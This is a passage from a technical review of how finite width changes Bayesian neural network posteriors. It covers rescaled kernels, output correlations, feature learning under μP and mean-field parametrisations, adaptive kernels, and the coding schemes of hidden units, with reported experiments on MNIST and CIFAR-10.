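Their main tests used networks with 200 units per layer, up to about ten hidden layers, and up to 500 examples. The tasks were telling zeros from ones in MNIST, telling cars from planes in CIFAR-10, and learning a linear function of Gaussian inputs. The infinite-width prediction became less accurate with depth and with more data. The rescaled kernel accounted for 95 to 99 percent of the gap between that prediction and the sampled networks, in both training and test error. In one ReLU experiment, finite width lowered the test error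 at some depths and raised it at others. The rescaled kernel reproduces this change of sign, which a first-order correction in 1/N cannot.

The predictions gradually worsen beyond three hidden layers on Gaussian inputs with α = 2.5. With error function units, the mismatch in test error was at most 5 to 8 percent.

A more serious failure occurred on CIFAR-10, with α = 2.5, low noise (κ = 0.01) and at least six ReLU layers. The sampler first stayed on a plateau where the errors matched the theory. Then the training error, and in some cases the test error, dropped sharply to a level the theory does not predict. The plateau can last for millions of updates, so a shorter experiment would have appeared to confirm the theory. Four sampling algorithms gave the same result, and the drop became more pronounced when N and P grew at a fixed ratio, so larger networks do not remove it. In this regime,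 the theory describes a long-lived intermediate state rather than the true posterior.

### A matrix in place of a number

For a network with D outputs that share their hidden units, the factor Q becomes a D × D matrix. In the linear network without noise, define R = YᵀC⁻¹Y/P, where Y is the P × D matrix of labels. The same derivation gives

Q² − (1 − α)Q − αR = 0,

and the posterior covariance of output a at x and output b at x′ involves Q_ab C(x, x′). Li and Sompolinsky point out that the eigenvalues of Q obey separate equations, like the one for a single output.

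Suppose there are two outputs and R has 2.5 on the diagonal and −1.5 off it, so its eigenvalues are 4 and 1. At α = 1, Q has eigenvalues 2 and 1, so its diagonal entries are 1.5 and its off-diagonal entries are −0.5. The uncertainties of the two outputs at a new input therefore have correlation −1/3, which restores part of the dependence between outputs that Neal found lacking in the infinite network.

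The entries of Q can also be measured in a single network, because Q_ab is the overlap of the readout vectors of outputs a and b. In *Kernel shape renormalization explains output-output correlations in finite Bayesian one-hidden-layer networks*, Baglioni, Giambagli and colleagues (2024) measured these overlaps by sampling networks that classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images into ten classes, with 1,000 training examples. The overlaps matched the theory at α = 0.1, where they were very small, and at α = 1. At α = 1, the overlaps between cars, ships and trucks were about −0.1, on a scale where a random readout vector has overlap 1 with itself. They attribute this to images of similar classes having similar hidden features, so that the network needs opposing readout vectors to tell them apart.

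These correlations did not give the networks a clear advantage. Baglioni, Giambagli and colleagues also trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer using Adam and tuned them carefully. On two image datasets, the best networks were about as accurate as the best infinite-width predictor, but slightly worse on CIFAR-10 when P was about 15 times N.

In convolutional networks the factor becomes a matrix over positions in the image. For one hidden layer with S positions and a separate readout weight at each, the posterior kernel is

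(1/S) Σ_a Σ_b Q_ab K_ab(x, x′),

where K_ab compares position a in one image with position b in the other. With infinitely many channels, Q is the identity and the formula reduces to the earlier kernel, which compares only matching positions. At finite α the labels can make the off-diagonal entries nonzero, and different positions contribute again. Unlike a single number, this matrix does not cancel from the noiseless mean.

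Baglioni and colleagues tested a version for deeper convolutional networks on 500 training images of pullovers and coats. It predicted much of the shift in the mean for individual images. Networks with fewer channels fitted the training data better but had larger test errors, so finite width did not help here either.

### How labels change the features

The scaled kernel QC predicts the outputs, but it is not the kernel of the trained hidden features. To find that kernel in the linear network, fix a readout vector w with squared length Q. The features must satisfy Φw = **y**, so the labels determine them completely in the direction of w. In the other N − 1 directions they keep their prior distribution. The average empirical kernel after training is therefore

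(1 − 1/N)C + **yy**ᵀ/(NQ).

Each kernel entry changes only by an amount of order 1/N, which is smaller than its random fluctuations of order 1/√N. But entries for two examples with labels of the same sign rise and the others fall, and in the proportional limit these small changes add up to a finite effect.

*Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (Corti, Pacelli and colleagues, 2025) measures this effect by the squared distance between the average feature vectors of two classes. For labels ±1, equally large classes and no noise, training adds 4/Q to this distance. If the inputs are orthogonal, so that C is the identity, the prior distance is 4/α, and at α = 1 training doubles it from 4 to 8. Here ρ = Q = 1, so the network's predictions have the same mean and variance as those of the Gaussian process, although training has moved the classes' average features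 further apart. Predictions alone are therefore not enough to tell whether a network has learned features.

For nonlinear units with mean zero, Corti and colleagues use the effective theory of Pacelli and colleagues to obtain the same formula with K in place of C. They calculate the distance for airplanes and automobiles in CIFAR-10 at different noise levels and find that it is largest at an intermediate level. The peak almost vanishes if the labels are random. The first-layer weights change by a finite amount, which grows almost linearly with α.

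Such learned features can be transferred to another task. In *Statistical mechanics of transfer learning in fully-connected networks in the proportional limit*, Ingrosso, Pacelli and colleagues (2024) consider a network trained on 800 examples of one task and a second network trained on 100 examples of a related task, with a penalty that ties the second network's input weights to the first's. When the width was about ten times the number of examples in the first task, the predicted gain was below 2 percent. Narrower networks gained more and did better than the infinitely wide network. The theory agreed well with simulated networks, but it relies on the same Gaussian approximation for nonlinear units and uses the replica method, a technique from physics that is not rigorous in general.

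### Solving for the whole kernel

Seroussi and colleagues started a second line of work that treats the full P × P kernel of the hidden features as the unknown, and Fischer and colleagues developed it further. Helias and colleagues present a version in which one looks for the kernel that maximises

−Nγ(K̂) − ½ **y**ᵀ(K̂ + κI)⁻¹**y** − ½ ln det(K̂ + κI).

The solution can change in shape as well as scale. For nonlinear units, γ can be approximated by a quadratic function around the limiting kernel. Its coefficients come from the covariances between products of activations, φ(h(x))φ(h(x′)), at different pairs of inputs. The kernel changes most easily in directions where these products vary strongly from unit to unit.

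For a linear network with one output, the scaled kernel and the kernel of the features give the same noiseless mean. At a new input x, training changes the entries of the feature kernel by f̄(x)**y**/(NQ), where f̄(x) is the predicted mean, and these extra terms cancel in the prediction formula. But the scaled kernel grows by the factor Q in every direction, while the feature kernel grows by the factor Q + α in the direction of the labels and hardly at all in the others. According to Helias and colleagues, Rubin and colleagues worked out the connection between the two approaches more generally and found that a change in the kernel's shape can alter how many examples a network needs to learn a task.

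The full-kernel approach can be inaccurate in the proportional limit, because it uses the rate function for a matrix that grows with N. For one linear layer, the exact density contains the term ½(N − P − 1) ln det K̂, where the rate function has ½N ln det K̂. Helias and colleagues note that the two agree if P is much smaller than N, or if the input dimension stays fixed while P and N grow. Outside these cases the error can be large. For 100 orthogonal inputs, 100 hidden units and labels ±2, the feature kernel in the direction of the labels should grow by a factor of 3, but maximising the expression above gives 2.56.

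The approach also takes more computation. With 1,000 training examples, each layer's kernel has 500,500 distinct entries, whereas the scaled kernel has one unknown per layer. Baglioni and colleagues therefore argue that any theory of adaptive kernels should be shown to improve on simple rescaling, not only on the infinite-width limit.

### A theorem for a fixed number of examples

Papagiannouli and colleagues proved in 2026 that labels can change the kernel of a deep nonlinear network, but in a different limit. They keep P fixed and raise the likelihood to the power N, so that the label term is of order N without any additional examples. They also divide the outputs by √N, which means that the labels are far larger than the prior's typical outputs. The posterior then concentrates on the kernel that minimises

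I(K̂) + ½ **y**ᵀ(K̂ + I)⁻¹**y**,

where I is the rate function of the last hidden layer's kernel. If the labels are not all zero, this kernel is never the limiting kernel K. For a linear hidden layer with a single input, K = 1 and a label of 2, it is 1.90.

The theorem requires no Gaussian approximation of the features and allows the shape of the kernel to change. It does not cover the proportional limit, because it does not allow the number of inputs to grow.

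Papagiannouli and colleagues tested the result on a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 128 units, trained on six points of a step function. They sampled the posterior with a version of Langevin dynamics that rejects some steps to remove the step-size error. At a test input outside the training range, the sampled outputs had a mean of 1.94, close to the predicted peak, and a standard deviation of 0.19. With the ordinary likelihood and scaling, the mean was 1.88 and the standard deviation 1.98.

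## The size of the readout weights and whether hidden layers learn

Papagiannouli and colleagues made the kernel depend on the labels at fixed P by dividing the outputs by √N and sharpening the likelihood. Dividing the outputs by √N is the same as giving the readout weights variance σ_w²/N² instead of σ_w²/N. Much of the theory of feature learning, for both Bayesian networks and gradient descent, starts from these smaller readout weights.

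### A random function that shrinks to zero

The integral over the readout weights works as before. Given the features, the outputs are exactly Gaussian at any width, with covariance

K̂ = (σ_w²/N²)ΦΦᵀ = G/N, where G = (σ_w²/N)ΦΦᵀ.

G, which was the empirical kernel under the earlier scaling, still converges to K, so K̂ shrinks like 1/N. For ReLU units with σ_w² = 2 and pre-activations of variance 1, the output has a standard deviation of 0.1 with 100 units and 0.01 with 10,000. The random function tends to zero at every input as N grows, and the NNGP describes only the rescaled function √N f.

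Labels do not shrink with the width, so a label of ordinary size now lies about √N standard deviations from zero. For noise-free labels, the logarithm of their probability given the features is, up to a constant,

−(N/2) **y**ᵀG⁻¹**y** − ½ ln det G.

The first term is ½**y**ᵀK̂⁻¹**y** with a minus sign, and it is of order N even if P is fixed. The logarithm of the prior density is about −Nγ(G), which is also of order N. The posterior therefore concentrates on the matrix G that minimises

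γ(G) + ½ **y**ᵀG⁻¹**y**.

As in the theorem of Papagiannouli and colleagues, this matrix equals K only if all labels are zero, because at G = K the slope of the rate function is zero but the slope of the label term is not.

For a linear hidden layer with one input, K = 1 and a label of 2, the minimum is at G = (1 + √17)/2 ≈ 2.56. With 100 units, moving G from 1 to 2.56 lowers the prior density by a factor of about e³¹ but raises the probability of the label by about e¹²². The hidden features therefore grow by the same factor at every large width. Under the earlier scaling, the same label raises the expected kernel by only 0.3 percent with 1,000 units.

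### One step of gradient descent

The size of the readout weights also decides whether gradient descent changes the hidden features. Take one hidden layer and one training input x₁ of length 1, and let e = y − f(x₁) be the error. A gradient step with learning rate η on the input weights changes the pre-activation of unit i by

Δh_i = η e w_i φ′(h_i),

and these changes move the output by approximately

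Σ_i w_i φ′(h_i) Δh_i = η e Σ_i w_i² φ′(h_i)².

If the readout weights have typical size s, the pre-activations change by order ηs and the output by order ηNs². For both changes to be of order 1, s must be 1/N and η must be N, which makes the readout variance of order 1/N².

With the usual s = 1/√N, a step that changes the output by order 1 changes each pre-activation by only about 1/√N, or 0.01 at 10,000 units. A learning rate of η = √N would move the pre-activations by order 1, but it would also move the output by order √N, and training would diverge.

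Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended this argument to networks of any depth in which the initial variance and the learning rate of each layer are powers of the width. They proved that if the activations and outputs stay bounded and training changes the function at all, the infinite-width limit either learns features or follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. In every limit that learns features, the initial function is zero. The proof covers tanh and a smooth approximation of ReLU, and it assumes the number of training steps does not grow with the width.

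Networks in a fixed-kernel limit gain nothing from pretraining, the common practice of training a network on one task and then replacing its readout with one trained on the same features for another task. The features after the first task give the same kernel as random ones. Yang and Hu therefore tested the feature-learning limit on word embeddings and on classifying handwritten characters from a few examples, where learned representations matter. It outperformed both the NTK and finite networks, and the finite networks approached it as they widened.

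The size of the readout weights has a similar effect in recurrent networks. *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* cites an observation by Schuessler and colleagues that changing this size moves training between a regime where the recurrent connections act as a fixed reservoir and one where training restructures them.

### Mean-field and maximal-update parametrisations

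A parametrisation is a rule for how the initial weights and learning rates change with the width N. For one hidden layer, the mean-field parametrisation writes the output as an average, (1/N) Σ_i a_i φ(h_i), where the variance of the a_i does not depend on N. The readout weights w_i = a_i/N therefore have variance proportional to 1/N².

A variance of 1/N² is too small for the matrices between hidden layers. The pre-activations would tend to zero, and Yang and Hu point out that the function would stay at its initial value during training. Their maximal-update parametrisation, or μP, keeps the variance 1/N between hidden layers and uses 1/N² only for the readout. For one hidden layer, it is equivalent to the mean-field parametrisation.

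*Tensor Programs V* (2022) gives the rules for stochastic gradient descent and Adam. The table shows only the dependence on the width N and the input dimension d. The standard parametrisation uses one learning rate for all layers.

| Weights | Variance, standard | Variance, μP | SGD learning rate, μP | Adam learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1/d | 1/d | N | 1 |
| Between hidden layers | 1/N | 1/N | 1 | 1/N |
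| Readout | 1/N | 1/N² | 1/N | 1/N |

In transformers, μP also divides the attention scores by N instead of √N, as Yang's earlier theory did.

### Starting the readout at zero

One can also initialise all readout weights to zero and the hidden weights randomly. The initial function is then exactly zero at any width and K̂ = 0, so the NNGP does not describe the initial output.

The NNGP kernel still appears in the first training step. The gradient of each hidden weight contains a factor from the readout, which is zero, so only the readout moves. With the learning rate η/N from the table, the output after one step on the squared error is

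f(x) = (η/σ_w²) Σ_μ y_μ G(x, x_μ),

and in a wide network G is close to K. After this step the readout weights are of order 1/N. From the second step on, the large learning rate of the input weights moves the pre-activations by order 1, as it would from a random start with variance 1/N².

With the smaller learning rates of the NTK limit, readout weights that start at zero stay so small that training the hidden layers contributes nothing to the change in the output. The network converges to **k**ᵀK⁻¹**y**, the posterior mean of the NNGP, without the random term that a random initial function leaves. For the two orthogonal inputs and three ReLU layers used earlier, every wide network that starts this way predicts 0.605, whereas the average prediction is 0.265 when the readout weights start at random with variance 1/N.

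### What large models use

Each rule in the table leaves a constant free, and *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) points out that one can always choose the constants so that the standard parametrisation and μP agree at one width. The two differ only in how they change the settings for another width, so a single model does not belong to one or the other. If they agree at width 128, as in some experiments in *Tensor Programs V*, then at width 8,192 the readout variance is 64 times smaller under μP than under the standard parametrisation.

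The main practical reason to choose μP is that it saves tuning. For a ReLU network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192 in the standard parametrisation but stayed the same in μP. *Tensor Programs V* also tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and used the same settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7 percent as much computation as the final training run.

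According to *Transferable Graph Metanetworks*, μP is popular because of this transfer. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) reports that the mean-field parametrisation is not commonly used, while μP has become more popular in recent research. It is unclear how many of the largest current models use μP.

Networks in the standard parametrisation also learn features in practice. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* gives two plausible reasons: the networks have finite width, and their learning rates are larger than the infinite-width analysis allows. Yang and Hu's theorem therefore doesn't imply that a standard network of ordinary width keeps its random features.

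### Kernels that adapt to the labels

Yang and Hu remark that their feature-learning limits are incompatible with a Bayesian view, because the function becomes deterministic. Bayesian inference does fail when the label noise has fixed variance κ, because K̂ + κI tends to κI, so the predictions shrink like 1/N and the posterior hardly differs from the prior. The Bayesian theories avoid this by scaling the noise variance as κ/N, which is equivalent to multiplying the loss by N.

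Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, solve this case for deep networks with fixed P and infinite width. They divide the output by a further constant, called g here, which sets the strength of feature learning. Let Gˡ be the P × P kernel of layer l, and γ(Gˡ | Gˡ⁻¹) the rate function of that kernel given the one below. With unit weight variances, the posterior kernels minimise

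Σ_l γ(Gˡ | Gˡ⁻¹) + (g²/2) **y**ᵀ(Gᴸ + κI)⁻¹**y**.

Each rate function is itself a maximum over a P × P matrix k, as in its earlier definition, so the whole problem is a minimisation over kernels with a maximisation inside it. Lauditi and colleagues solve it numerically by alternating gradient steps, and they estimate the expectations in the rate functions by sampling. The prediction is ridge regression with the adapted kernel:

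f(x) = **g**(x)ᵀ(Gᴸ + κI)⁻¹**y**,

where **g**(x) lists the last-layer kernel values between x and the training inputs. As g tends to zero, the label term disappears and the kernels return to the NNGP recursion.

For linear networks with orthogonal inputs, a label vector of length 1 and no noise, the kernel of hidden layer l grows only in the direction of the labels, by the factor c_l = (1 + g²/c_L)ˡ, where L is the number of hidden layers. With g = 2 and three hidden layers, the factors are 1.75, 3.06 and 5.34, so the last layer adapts the most.

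Given the features, the outputs are still Gaussian, before and after conditioning on the labels, but their variance is now of order 1/N. The pre-activations at the training inputs are no longer Gaussian, and their density in layer l is proportional to a Gaussian density with covariance Gˡ⁻¹ times exp(φ(**h**)ᵀkφ(**h**)), where **h** lists one unit's pre-activations and k is the maximising matrix. Given **h**, the unit's pre-activation at a new input is still Gaussian, because the labels constrain the network only at the training inputs.

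Lauditi and colleagues also derive a kernel for ordinary gradient descent with weight decay of strength λ. Suppose that multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by cᵐ, where m = L + 1 for a ReLU network without biases. Weight decay then shrinks the output at the rate λm f(x), while the errors push it by Σ_μ Θ(x, x_μ)(y_μ − f(x_μ)), where Θ is the NTK at the current weights. At the end of training the two balance, and solving for f gives

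f(x) = **θ**(x)ᵀ(Θ + λmI)⁻¹**y**,

with **θ**(x) the values of the final Θ between x and the training inputs. Without weight decay, the influence of the initial weights never fades and the formula fails. In a test with 5,000 hidden units and 300 CIFAR-10 images, the trained network matched the formula with weight decay and missed it without.

In distinguishing airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10, both adaptive kernels had a lower test loss than the NNGP predictor with enough data. With few examples, the NNGP predictor was sometimes better because the adaptive kernels overfitted. The theory also reproduced the networks' feature kernels and non-Gaussian pre-activations. The evidence for deep networks is weaker. For a ReLU network with five hidden layers and 1,000 images, Lauditi and colleagues started the solver from the trained network's own kernels with some noise added. This test shows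 that those kernels are a stable solution, but not that the solver could have found them without training the network.

### What the hidden units represent

A kernel does not show which units carry the information. It is the same, up to a constant factor, whether each class activates one unit or half of the units. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, therefore derived the posterior of single units in the limit where N, P and the input dimension all go to infinity, with almost no label noise.

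The prior variance of the readout weights a_i has to shrink as the number of training examples P grows, because otherwise the weights grow during learning and undo the 1/N scaling, where N is the width of the hidden layer. For example, suppose a network has one linear hidden layer, orthogonal inputs and labels ±1. If the a_i have prior variance 1 in the mean-field notation, then with 10,000 examples their posterior variance is about 100, and each kernel entry changes by only 0.01. If the prior variance is 1/P instead, the posterior variance is 1, and the kernel entry for two examples of the same class rises from 0 to 1. Under the usual readout scaling with N = P = 500, that entry would rise by 0.002.

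The units organise this kernel differently depending on the nonlinearity:

- In linear networks, every unit responds to all classes with a different strength, which is proportional to its readout weights. The readout weights are Gaussian, and so are the unit's pre-activations given these weights.
- With sigmoidal units, whose activations lie between 0 and 1, the readout weights take only a few distinct values. Large groups of units share one value and respond to the same combination of classes.
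- With ReLU units and one hidden layer, a few units carry the task. In an example with three classes, there was one such unit per class, with a readout weight a_i and an activation both of order √N. Their product cancels the factor 1/N, so a single unit can produce an output of order 1. The remaining units hardly distinguish the classes.

The ReLU result is the opposite of what Neal described in the Gaussian process limit, where hidden units are individually of no importance. In the sigmoidal and ReLU networks, units in the last hidden layer also kept their roles throughout the sampling, although any permutation of the units would give an equally probable network. In the sigmoidal network, the label value used for "not this class" determined which combinations of classes the units responded to. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky also found such codes after training without noise, and suspect that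 nobody had seen them before because weight decay rarely depends on the size of the dataset.

### Whether the learned features improve predictions

In linear networks, the mean prediction is the same as the Gaussian process's, despite the learned features. On three classes of MNIST digits, the networks of van Meegen and Sompolinsky had smaller errors than the Gaussian process for all three kinds of units, mainly because the variance of their predictions almost vanished. Baglioni and colleagues reach the same conclusion for deeper networks with P comparable to N. Averaging many draws from the Gaussian process would remove the same variance without feature learning.

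Lauditi and colleagues, by contrast, found that their kernels gave a lower loss than even the mean of the Gaussian process. Part of that gain may come from weaker shrinkage, since a kernel that has grown in the direction of the labels pulls the predictions less towards zero when there is noise. Their networks also had far more units than examples, and their prior did not shrink the readout as P grew.

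Neither group showed an advantage on a hard task at scale. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky trained a network with two sigmoidal hidden layers of 1,000 units on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and it classified 45 percent of test images correctly. The fully connected Gaussian process of Lee and colleagues had reached about 56 percent with 45,000 training images, although it used different nonlinearities and a tuned kernel.
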